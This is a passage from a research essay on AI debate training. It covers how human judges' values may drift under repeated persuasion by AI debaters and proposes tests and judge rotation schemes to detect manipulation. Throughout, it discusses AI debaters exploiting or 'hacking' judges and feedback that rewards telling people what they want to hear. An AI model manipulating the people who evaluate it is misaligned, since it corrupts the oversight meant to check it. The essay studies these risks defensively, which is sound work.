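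In their main experiment on repeated persuasion, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbots of one randomly chosen group began arguing against their users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had one openly persuasive conversation. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the repeated arguments was growing.

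This is some evidence against build-up, but the participants heard very little persuasion. Four in ten never encountered the subject, and the others usually encountered it as a brief remark in a conversation about something else. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those who gave it few, but their views moved no further. Even 1.87 conversations is fewer than a judge might hear in one morning.

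*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a judge's schedule by having 770 Italian adults discuss one topic with the same AI model in four weekly sessions of ten turns each. After each session, participants rated how far their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original arguments. The researchers published the results as a dataset for others to analyse. The dataset has no control group that skipped the conversations, so researchers can't use it to separate the AI's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues name the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

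### Attitudes after hearing both sides

Deliberative polls are closer to debate because participants hear people who disagree. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then repeat the survey. Average opinions often move substantially, even though participants hear both sides.

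Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked in *DeliberationBench* whether conversations with AI models move people in the same directions. They took 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models. Three quarters discussed one of these subjects and the rest discussed travel.

Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the AI conversations as it had in the polls. The association was significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but absent among people who discussed travel. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These averages count movement in either direction, including the random changes people make when they answer twice.

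But the polls brought participants' opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation of their answers by 0.13 points, while the AI conversations increased it by about 0.1. That increase was not significantly different from the increase in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the AI conversations.

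Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, and their models acted as discussion partners, not advocates. A debate judge hears opposing advocates, as participants in a deliberative poll do, but usually has no other citizens to talk to. If judges still behave like poll participants, their average view will shift and they will agree with one another more. Developers who track only how often judges agree could then mistake the shift for better judging.

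### Evidence on values

An opinion about taxes depends on both beliefs about what a tax would do and values about who should pay. Researchers have rarely separated the two, but a few studies come closer to measuring values.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article and had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then looked at 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical.

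The receipts are useful because they record what students did when nobody was asking about their values. They don't show whether the students had come to care more about animals or had learned how farms treat them. The students also studied an argument for one conclusion, whereas a judge would also hear the reply to it. The method carries over best, because a judge's choices in ordinary work may reveal a change that the judge wouldn't report.

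In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to change moral judgments directly. Fifty-three people read short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral the behavior was on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again.

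| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The shifts did not fade, unlike most of the political ones. But the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high and low ratings tend to move anyway when people rate again. The control scenarios can't fully rule out this explanation, because high ratings moving down and low ratings moving up would cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses excluded it, but the sample was small. The chatbot also had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers, so a judge's view of one moral question may change without affecting their views on closely related ones.

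People's values can also shift when no one is trying to persuade them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Some dilemmas contrasted harming one person as a means of saving others with harming someone as a side effect. The order of the dilemmas changed verdicts by similar amounts in all three groups. It also changed which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the principle that harm as a side effect is easier to justify than harm as a means.

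The experiment took place in one sitting, so it doesn't show that the new principles lasted. But the finding transfers well to paid judges, who also decide one case after another and try to stay consistent. If the first twenty debates happen to favour frank answers, a judge may form a principle that fits those verdicts and apply it to the next two hundred. Hiring experts in ethics would probably not prevent this. Developers can at least give each judge the debates in a different random order, so that the effects don't bias all the judges in the same direction.

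### Defending a verdict and hearing a claim again

People who have to argue for a position often come to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at two international debating competitions, where organisers assign teams to sides at random. By the time the debates began, debaters' attitudes, confidence and answers to factual questions had shifted towards their assigned side, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. Hearing the other team's arguments did not bring the two sides' views back together. The researchers took all their measurements during the competitions, so they could not tell how long the shift lasted.

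A judge has no assigned side, which removes the main cause of this effect. But many debate experiments ask judges to explain their verdicts, and a written explanation is a short argument for one side. A judge who has written fifty explanations of why frankness matters may come to believe it more strongly. Developers could test this by asking only a random half of the judges for explanations. Michael and colleagues used the same people as debaters and judges, which developers should avoid.

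Repetition can make a statement seem true without any argument. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), students rated the truth of sixty plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in all three sessions. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed level. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

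Debate training could produce a lot of repetition, because debaters reuse whatever wins. Opponents may add to it, since refuting a claim usually involves restating it. Judges are supposed to check claims as they read, which could protect them. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, found that if people rated a false statement's accuracy when they first read it, repetition did not make it seem truer, provided they knew enough to spot the error. Judges in debate training often don't know enough, so repetition is still likely to make false claims more believable when no debater refutes them well. These experiments did not test whether repetition also makes people care more about something, such as frankness.

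### A design for detecting judge drift

Developers have to measure drift in their own judges, starting before the first debate, because none of this evidence gives a rate of drift that they could subtract from their judges' verdicts.

The first step would be to build an anchor set, a fixed set of cases that judges decide again at intervals. It should contain three kinds of material.

- Factual questions with known answers, on subjects that come up in the debates. These detect belief change.
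- Trade-off questions that state the facts and ask only for a choice. These detect value change.
- Finished debates from before training, which test whether judges still give the same verdict on the same transcript. These can also detect a new taste in arguments, for example for statistics.

For a trade-off question in the medical case, developers might tell judges that full information would spare 100 patients weeks of worry but lead $N$ of them to treat themselves wrongly. Judges would choose between full information and referral with $N$ set at 1, 2, 5 and 10. Suppose a judge accepts full information up to $N = 2$ at the start and up to $N = 5$ three months later. The stated facts are the same, so the judge has probably come to weigh the two outcomes differently. But the judge may not believe the stated facts, so developers should also ask each time how many patients the judge thinks would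 really treat themselves wrongly. If that estimate has fallen, the judge's beliefs could have changed instead of their values.

Judges may repeat answers they remember to seem consistent, which would hide drift. Developers can write two or three versions of each case with different names and details, test the versions on other people to check that they get similar answers, and rotate them when retesting judges. They should also mix these cases into ordinary work without marking them as tests, and never let debaters train on them.

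Repeating the questions shows that judges have changed, but not whether the debates or something else, such as a news story about a misdiagnosis, changed them. To isolate the effect of the debates, developers can recruit twice as many judges as they need and randomly hold half in reserve. The reserves judge no debates, so they serve as fresh judges when they answer the anchor set at the end. A random portion of them can answer it at the beginning to provide a starting figure.

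Suppose the working judges choose full information in 40% of trade-off questions at the start and 55% after three months. Among the reserves, the figure goes from 40% to 45%. The estimated drift is

$$(55 - 40) - (45 - 40) = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

The other 5 points would have happened without the debates. Developers could test whether two-sided argument limits drift by adding a third group that judges consultancies instead of debates.

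If judges who dislike frank answers quit, the remaining judges will look as if they have moved towards frankness. Many participants can be lost this way or for other reasons: only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered for Carrillo and colleagues' study reached the final dataset. Developers should compare the starting answers of judges who left with those of judges who stayed, and pay those who leave to answer the anchor set one last time.

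Finally, the working judges should take a break from debates and answer the anchor set again, perhaps after one month and after three. A shift that remains fits the definition of judge drift, whether or not the change is welcome. Even if a shift disappears, it still affected the verdicts given while it lasted.

### How many judgments and how many judges

To compare two groups of independent judgments, developers need roughly

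$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

judgments in each group, where $p$ is the share choosing a given answer and $d$ is the smallest shift worth detecting. The 16 comes from $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With $p$ near 0.5, a 10-point shift takes $16 \times 0.25 / 0.1^2 = 400$ judgments per group. A 5-point shift takes 1,600, because halving the shift quadruples the number.

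A follow-up after a break needs more judgments than the original test. If 40% of a 10-point shift is left after a month, as in the political studies, developers need 2,500 judgments per group to detect the remaining 4 points. If only 14% is left, they need about 20,000. A small follow-up that finds no shift is therefore poor evidence that judges have recovered.

Asking the same judge about the same case twice reduces these numbers, because it cancels whatever is constant about that judge and that case. What matters then is the share of answers that differ between the two sessions, $u$. The number of before-and-after pairs is about

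$$\frac{8u}{d^2}$$

Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study changed up to about 20% of their answers without anyone persuading them. With $u = 0.2$, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 160 pairs, or 320 judgments in all, compared with 800 for two separate groups. If a control group also answers twice, each group needs about 320 pairs, because the comparison then includes the random changes in both. These pair counts don't apply to reserves who answer only once.

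Clustering works in the other direction. Twenty answers from one judge tell developers less than one answer from each of twenty judges, because a judge who favours frankness in one case will tend to favour it in others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, $\text{ICC}$, which is 0 if answers from the same judge are no more alike than answers from different judges and 1 if they are identical. With $m$ answers per judge, developers have to multiply the number of judgments by

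$$1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}$$

For 20 answers per judge and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, this comes to 2.9.

| Shift to detect | Independent judgments per group | With 20 per judge | Judges per group | Judges needed even with unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 1,160 | 58 | 40 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 4,640 | 232 | 160 |
| 4 points | 2,500 | 7,250 | 363 | 250 |

The last column is the independent number multiplied by the intraclass correlation. A team with 20 judges in each group would probably miss a 10-point difference between the groups, even if it asked them thousands of questions.

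Before-and-after comparisons reduce this problem by removing each judge's usual leaning, but judges still differ in how far they drift. If individual drifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, developers would need about 32 judges to detect an average drift of 5 points, even if they could measure every judge perfectly. The analysis should therefore use the judge as its unit rather than the single answer, for example by calculating one change score per judge and comparing the averages.

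The debates are also clustered by training run. If all the judges read arguments from one run, they may drift in the same way because of quirks in those arguments, such as frequent stories about patronised patients. Adding judges gives a more precise estimate of that run's effect on them, but testing whether debate training usually has the same effect requires more runs.

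## Telling a judge who has learned from one who has been manipulated

An anchor set might show that a team's judges have raised the weight they put on usefulness from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the change has lasted, but it can't show whether the change is a fault. People who work through several hundred disputes about medical advice should understand the subject better by the end, and some may have good reason to change their priorities. Developers need to know what led the judges to change before deciding whether to keep rewarding debaters for the new verdicts.

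### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers haven't agreed on what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews their proposed definitions, most of which have convincing counterexamples.

If manipulation meant getting around a person's reason, the way people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly anything would count. Even someone on the receiving end of a guilt trip is still thinking about what to do. Counting every influence that isn't a rational argument would be too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to people don't seem manipulative, even if the viewer already knew the facts. The writer Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique, then volunteered to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He already knew it was unpleasant, so no argument or new fact changed his view,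 but few people would say that anyone had manipulated him.

Manipulation can also work through reasons. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who puts biblical references into speeches so that religious voters will think he is like them. The plan depends on the voters reasoning from what they hear. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) define rational persuasion as open use of evidence and argument, and manipulation as covert use of weaknesses in how people decide. They admit that there may be no clear line between the two, for example when someone presents only the facts that support one side, as debaters often do. Their definition also leaves out open manipulation, such as a teenager nagging for a phone.

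On a second account, the test is whether the person would have accepted the process beforehand. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that people would accept a good deal of manipulation, because courtship often involves it and might be impossible without it. A judge might likewise agree in advance to hear moving stories that a debater has picked to win, but this consent wouldn't show that the judge learned anything from them.

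People may also refuse a process that would have taught them something. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist might refuse to read it. That could be a sensible precaution against brainwashing or a refusal to consider a better view of life, and the altruist's reluctance doesn't show which it is.

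The third account relies on what the person thinks afterward. Jones and Bergen say that people who have changed their minds through rational persuasion understand why and endorse the result, while people who discover manipulation feel "played". This makes sense for ordinary tricks. But Carlsmith points out that victims of a thorough enough brainwashing would also describe the experience as seeing the light, and concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap". There are everyday counterexamples too. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She might be grateful for the rest of her life, but it would still have been better if the friend had found another way.

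The last account ties manipulation to truth. In Robert Noggle's early version, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of an ideal by believing something false, attending to what doesn't matter, or feeling an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this kind of account the most influential, but rejects it. Peer pressure is a problem for it, because a teenager who takes up smoking to keep friends may have no false beliefs about the cigarettes or the friends. Manipulation can also produce true beliefs, as when a scientist leaves out an awkward result so that the public will reach the right conclusion. An honest witness who misremembers a date misleads people without manipulating them.

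Noggle's version is also harder to apply when the influencer is an AI system. It depends on what the influencer thinks people ought to believe or feel, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centred. Nobody knows whether an AI debater has any such view about its judge. Klenk's own proposal doesn't require one. It defines a manipulator as someone who tries to influence people without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. This fits debate training rather well, since a vote earns the same reward whatever produced it. But it would make every argument from a debater trained this way manipulative, including the sound ones, so it can't help developers decide which verdicts to keep.

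Some framing is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, but that doesn't excuse using framing to manipulate a judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into people, and who uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Framing that a debater learns in training is closer to the shove than to an accidental bump, because training keeps whichever framing wins.

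Developers can work without an agreed definition of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that agreeing on one often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether it is a problem. Each account of manipulation gives developers a feature to look for.

### Whether people would notice

AI safety researchers have argued about a related question: if something damaged people's values, would they notice and recover?

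Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI, compares people to image classifiers. A classifier can do well on ordinary photographs but give confident wrong answers on unfamiliar ones or ones altered to fool it. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. They developed under familiar conditions, and outside those conditions people's judgments might be close to random.

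An AI system that sincerely tries to help could push people outside those conditions. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adjust, or offer pleasures that part of them cannot resist. If they ask it for moral arguments, it might produce some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A system that searches for whatever people approve of most may also, in effect, search for the cases where their approval is least reliable.

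Dai adds that manipulating people is easier than protecting them from manipulation. Anyone trying to change a person's values can check whether the person has accepted the new ones, but there is no such measure for protecting people, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful discussion. In debate training, the judge's vote measures whether a debater has persuaded the judge. The opponent is supposed to protect the judge from manipulation, but training rewards the opponent for winning votes too.

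Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, agrees with much of this, including that it is much harder to deliberate well than to manipulate someone. But he thinks an idealised version of a person could choose its own safeguards. It could decide which experiences to have, and avoid a dangerous argument until it was ready. People could improve their situation in small steps, approving each step before they take it and choosing the next once they are slightly wiser, so nobody would need to specify the perfect judge at the outset. Christiano concedes that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, and that different steps could favour different sides of a person with conflicting desires.

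Carlsmith doubts that the checking ever reaches a natural end. Suppose you define what is valuable for you as whatever ten copies of you would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. Why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? This is a problem for anyone who wants the process to define what is right. It matters less to someone who only wants advice better than their own first thoughts, which seems to be all that Christiano's small steps require.

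Real judges have few of these protections. Christiano's essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* argues that people should work out what they want separately from the competition for money and power, perhaps by leaving that competition to AI systems. He finds persuasion the hardest part to separate, because people need to talk to one another to deliberate, and every conversation is also a chance to manipulate. Debate training combines deliberation and competition on purpose. The judge deliberates by watching debaters compete, and can't choose the arguments or put off the ones that seem risky.

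In the comments on that essay, Dai guessed that bad deliberation would make people lose well over half of what the future could be worth. Christiano guessed they would lose about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. They disagree mainly about whether people can recover. Christiano saw little evidence that people get permanently stuck. Dai had no direct evidence that they do, but he described acquaintances who had become certain that hacked voting machines had stolen an election, and he couldn't talk them out of it. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs partly support both views, since arguing with an AI had a lasting effect but left most of the belief in place.

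A third participant thought reflection itself was the danger, because reasoning can lead people to extremes that gut feelings can hold them back from. The participant argued that if a grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, the feeling that this is wrong should stop them. Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures who seem to be conscious. Instinct is a poor guide to whether the player may switch the game off, and leaving it on isn't automatically safe if it uses resources that could do more good elsewhere. Dai later suggested that intuition and reasoning should check each other, though he noted that both can be wrong in the same direction.

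All three positions rest on premises that nobody has established. Dai must assume that values can be mistaken by some standard other than the person's present approval. Otherwise, as one critic objected, a corrupted value is only a new one. His estimate of the damage also depends on people seldom recovering. Christiano must assume that the first steps are sound and that people are safe from manipulators while they take them, because someone already under a manipulator's influence would approve the wrong steps. Trusting gut feelings makes sense only if they stay the same while the arguments change, but reading two hundred stories about patronised patients may change a judge's gut feelings.

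Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, worries that ordinary feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even when nobody set out to build one. Developers can train a model to persuade by asking raters whether they felt persuaded, but to train it to explain things correctly, they need experts who can check the explanations. In 2021, she thought persuasion was perhaps a tenth as serious as the standard risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. She argued that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short encounters with strangers. Later experiments on political persuasion weaken that argument, though most of the effect they found faded. Barnes expected stronger persuasion from AI systems that people talk to for months, and a paid judge may spend that long reading one system's arguments.

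### Six tests

Developers have to proceed before this dispute is settled, but they can look for signs that a judge's change of mind depended on something other than the merits of the case.

| Test | Suggests learning | Suggests manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the technique to the other side | It helps the side with the better case much more | It helps both sides about equally |
| Reverse the order | Judges reach about the same view | Their view depends on which case came first |
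| Disclose the technique and ask again | Judges keep their view and can give a reason for it | Many of them withdraw it |
| Let the opponent rebut | Only a sound rebuttal changes their minds | An empty rebuttal works as well as a sound one |
| Give fresh judges only the verified facts | They agree with the post-debate judges | They agree with the pre-debate judges |
| Ask again later | The view lasts, or returns with a reminder of the evidence | The view fades, even with the evidence at hand |

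**Swapping sides.** The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that for a manipulator "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". Carlsmith discusses a similar test, which asks whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. On questions with known answers, developers can give a technique to each side in turn, as Liu and colleagues did, and compare how much it adds to each side's chance of winning:

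$$D = g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose quoting a survey the judge can check adds 12 percentage points when the right side does it and 2 when the wrong side does. Then $D$ is 12 − 2 = 10. If flattering the judge adds 9 points for either side, $D$ is 0.

However, a $D$ of 0 doesn't prove manipulation. Clear writing also helps whoever uses it. And as Carlsmith notes, people grow attached to whichever hometown they have, and nobody thinks less of the attachment for that. The test also misses arguments whose content corrupts people, like the egoist novel, because nobody can use the same content to argue for the other side.

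**Reversing the order.** Someone who weighs evidence correctly ends up in the same place whichever piece comes first. Suppose a judge thinks the odds are 2 to 3 that many referred patients never see a doctor. A survey then turns up that would be six times as likely if this were true, along with clinic records that would be half as likely. The judge should multiply the odds by both numbers:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 = 2$$

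The odds are now 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%, in either order. People who have heard one version can't judge the other as if they hadn't, so developers need different judges for each order.

A judge who has learned honestly can still fail this test by reaching a different conclusion when the arguments are reordered. Some arguments make sense only after others, a reply has to follow the claim it answers, and tired judges skim whatever comes second. In a similar test, the order in which professional philosophers saw moral dilemmas changed the principles they endorsed. A manipulated judge can also pass, because a moving enough story will persuade them wherever it appears.

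Developers can test for manipulation by telling the judge, after the verdict, what the debater did and then asking for the verdict again. They might disclose, for example, that the debater told this story because similar stories had won more often in training. Some judges will change their answer merely because they were asked twice or became suspicious, so a second group should get an equally true but harmless note, such as how long the debater took to prepare. If 30% withdraw their verdict after the disclosure and 12% after the harmless note, the disclosure itself accounts for about 18 percentage points.

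A judge can also withdraw a sound verdict out of annoyance at the debater. A more serious problem, which Carlsmith raises, is that a changed judge may approve of the change. Developers can partly check for this by describing the technique to people who haven't heard the debate and asking whether they would agree to it. These people stand in for the judge's earlier self, so the check has the same weaknesses as relying on that earlier self.

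Developers can test whether a judge is following an argument by letting the opponent rebut it. They should give some judges a sound rebuttal and others an irrelevant one of the same length and tone, since judges may change their verdict simply because they favour the last speaker. A judge who is following the argument will respond mainly to the sound rebuttal. However, whoever writes the rebuttals has to know which one is sound. And if neither has any effect, the original argument might be unanswerable or the judge might have stopped listening.

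**Fresh judges with verified facts.** Suppose 30% of fresh judges prefer full information before they learn anything new, and 70% of judges prefer it after a debate. Of a further group of fresh judges, who get the verified facts from the debate but none of its arguments, 60% prefer it. The facts then account for

$$\frac{60 - 30}{70 - 30} = 75\%$$

of the shift. The other 25% came from something else in the debate, which could have been a trick or a good point about consistency that nobody would list as a fact. The result also depends on who picked the facts.

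Asking a judge again after a delay lets excitement wear off, but how long a view lasts is weak evidence of where it came from. In experiments, political views that AI systems had changed mostly drifted back, even though many of the arguments consisted of information. The moral shifts in Teng and colleagues' small study lasted, even though the chatbot pushed in a direction unrelated to the merits of each case. People also forget things they have properly learned, so developers should remind half the judges of the evidence before asking again. A judge who goes back to referral after a month, but chooses full information again after rereading the survey, had probably just forgotten the survey.

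### The two routes to full information

In the medical example, the judge can come to favour full information by learning that many referred patients never see a doctor, or by giving more weight to usefulness. The tests work fairly well in the first case.

If the survey is real, a debater arguing for referral won't have equally good evidence to cite, so citing surveys should help full information more than referral. Fresh judges who see the survey should also move towards full information. The rebuttal test is the most informative, because the verdict ought to depend on how much of the claim holds up. The survey lowered referral's caution score from 8 to 5. Suppose the opponent shows that it covered only one region with few doctors. A judge who then raises the score to 6 should still choose full information, by 5.4 to 5.2. At 7, referral wins by 5.8 to 5.4, so a judge who raises the score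 that far and still votes for full information is relying on something other than the survey.

Even so, a true fact can be part of a manipulation. The debater might know that most of the missing patients recovered without treatment, and leave this out. The judge would then reason correctly from true facts to a verdict that the full evidence might not support. Fresh judges given the same facts would reach the same verdict, and the judge's view could last for years. Only the opponent, or a fact-checker who looks beyond the transcript, is likely to catch the omission.

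On the second route, judges raise the weight on usefulness from 0.4 to 0.6 after several debates about how insulting it is to keep information from adults. Developers can write equally vivid stories about patients who misread what they were told, and see whether these lower the weight by as much. They can also switch the order of the two sets of stories. Suppose judges end at 0.6 when the stories about insulted patients come first and at 0.45 when they come second. The verdict then depends on the order, because at 0.45 referral wins 6.2 to 5.7. Fresh judges given the verified facts will stay near 0.4, since the debates produced no new facts.

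These results would show that the verdict depends on how the debate happened to go, which is a good reason not to train on it yet, but they wouldn't show that 0.6 is wrong. A judge who has never been ill may have learned from the stories what it is like when a doctor won't answer a question, as Hitchens learned from being waterboarded. After disclosure, such a judge might well say that the debater chose the stories to win but that they were still worth hearing, though a judge who had merely fallen for the stories might say the same.

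### Questions without an answer key

On factual questions, developers can measure how accurate the tests are by running them on debates where they know the right answer. They compare how often each test flags judges who moved to the wrong answer with how often it flags judges who moved to the right one. Suppose 100 judges change their minds, 70 of them correctly, and disclosure leads 60% of the mistaken judges and 20% of the correct ones to withdraw their new verdicts. Then 18 mistaken judges and 14 correct ones withdraw, so only about 56% of withdrawals come from mistaken judges.

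A second test with the same error rates would raise this to about 79% for judges who fail both, if the two tests erred independently. Their errors are probably correlated, because a judge who resents the debater may both withdraw the verdict after disclosure and accept any rebuttal. Honest arguments also sometimes mislead people, so a wrong answer doesn't prove manipulation.

Developers can't calculate any of these numbers for a question such as how much weight caution deserves. They can't sort the judges into 70 who were right and 30 who were wrong, so they can't count false alarms. $D$ has no meaning when neither side is right, though developers can still see that a technique works equally well for both. A list of verified facts leaves out the point in dispute. Disclosure and delay both end with developers consulting the post-debate judge, whose values they were trying to check.

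Dai made a similar point in response to Barnes. Raters can say whether a philosophical argument persuaded them as easily as they can for any other argument, but people know very little about what makes one correct. He therefore expects the gap between training for persuasion and training for truth to be widest in philosophy. In the long run, he would like researchers to understand good philosophical reasoning well enough for an AI system to do it.

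Developers might instead assume that tests that work on factual questions also work on values. If order effects usually accompany mistakes about detective stories, perhaps they accompany mistakes about caution too. Carlsmith considers a general version of this idea, which borrows standards of reasoning from subjects like physics, where people can check the results, and asks why those standards should carry over. Simplicity, for example, may be a virtue in science because the truth there is often simple, but that justification is missing if there is no independent truth about values. Even the preference for asking judges after a delay assumes that calm judgments are a better guide than excited ones.

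This objection may be too broad, because it would also undermine a good deal of ordinary moral advice, such as sleeping on a big decision. Developers can defend the tests more modestly by asking judges beforehand what should influence their views. Most would probably say that they don't want their idea of good medical advice to depend on which story they heard first. That answer would justify the order test for those judges without any theory of moral truth, though it wouldn't justify it for a judge who disagreed.

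Extreme results are easier to deal with. Carlsmith observes that a person's possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, yet nearly all would reject certain outcomes, such as a life devoted to eating bricks. Suppose a run of debates leaves a judge at $w = 1$, giving no weight to whether the advice harms anyone. The judge's earlier self, fresh judges and any plausible expert panel would all object, so developers can reject the verdicts without deciding which of these has authority. They will get no such agreement when the choice is between 0.4 and 0.6. Somebody then has to choose the weight, and the tests can only help ensure that the debaters haven't already chosen it.

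## Selecting, rotating and replacing judges

After a team chooses the standard its system should serve, it still needs people or AI models to apply that standard in thousands of debates. How the team picks these judges, how long each one serves, and whether they vote alone or together partly determine how far debaters can move the training target.

| Arrangement | Drift it limits | What it costs |
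|---|---|---|
| One experienced judge | None | Nobody else's verdict would reveal a change |
| Rotation | Build-up over months, if views fade during breaks | More judges to pay and keep in practice |
| Fresh judges | Anything left over from earlier debates | Skill, and constant recruiting |
| Panel that votes separately | Changes peculiar to one member | Several verdicts for each debate |
| Panel that deliberates | Changes peculiar to one member, if the others object | Time, and pressure to conform |
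| Frozen AI judge | Any change between debates | The standard in its training data stays, mistakes included |

### How long one person should judge

An experienced judge knows the debaters' tricks, and after catching three invented quotations will probably check the next one. But if one person gives all the verdicts, any change in that person's priorities directly changes the training target.

Rotation gives judges breaks in which their views can drift back. Assume again that each week of judging moves a judge's answers by $s$ points and that a share $k$ of any shift survives each week. If judges work for $a$ weeks, take $b$ weeks off and keep repeating this, the shift at the end of each working period levels off at

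$$\frac{s(1-k^a)}{(1-k)(1-k^{a+b})}$$

The table uses one point a week and the two rates of fading from the political studies ($k = 0.80$ and $k \approx 0.96$).

| Arrangement | Largest shift if views fade quickly | Largest shift if views fade slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge every week | 5 points | 23 points |
| Four weeks on, eight weeks off | 3 | 9 |
| A new judge every four weeks | 3 | 4 |
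| A new judge for every debate | 0 | 0 |

If shifts in judges' views fade quickly, rotation works about as well as replacing judges every month, without losing anyone's skill. If the shifts fade slowly, judges keep about 70% of the shift after an eight-week break, and replacement works much better. The zeros in the last row measure only the shift left over from earlier debates and don't include persuasion in the current one.

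Fresh judges are also less skilled. Carro and colleagues' human judges read one debate each, so their accuracy of 57.6% is a figure for complete beginners. If beginners are right 60% of the time and people with a hundred debates behind them are right 70% of the time, the difference is expensive. The number of verdicts it takes to show that the right answer wins more often is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

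where $p$ is the judges' accuracy. This is 24 for the beginners and 5.25 for the experienced judges, so beginners would have to judge about 4.6 times as many debates to give an equally clear signal.

New judges could gain some of this skill before they start by practising on old debates with known answers and getting feedback. The longest-serving judges are a poor choice to teach them, because they would pass on any standards they had picked up from the debaters.

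Developers can also have experienced judges check the quotations and statistics, then have fresh judges read what passes and decide how to trade usefulness against caution. Knowing how debaters fake quotations doesn't give a judge special authority on how much caution matters. The experienced judges may still drift in what they accept as evidence, but developers can detect this by testing them on questions with known answers.

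Replacing judges a few at a time is safer because newcomers and veterans can then judge some of the same debates. If the veterans choose full information more often, they may have drifted, or they may be better at spotting weak arguments for referral. Greater skill is an unlikely explanation if they are no more accurate than the newcomers on debates with known answers. The anchor set can show whether the veterans' answers have changed.

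### Panels that vote separately

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) propose juries as a defence. In Carro and colleagues' account, the argument is that systematic errors in a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce that risk. The paper leaves several questions open, including how much weight to give jurors' confidence, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether people and AI models should serve together.

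Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas by grouping verdicts that people had given alone after reading the same debate into 72 sets of three. They decided each group's verdict both by majority vote and by weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence after the debate. With weighting, one person at 90 out of 100 could outweigh two who disagreed at 40 and 45.

| Voting rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
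|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

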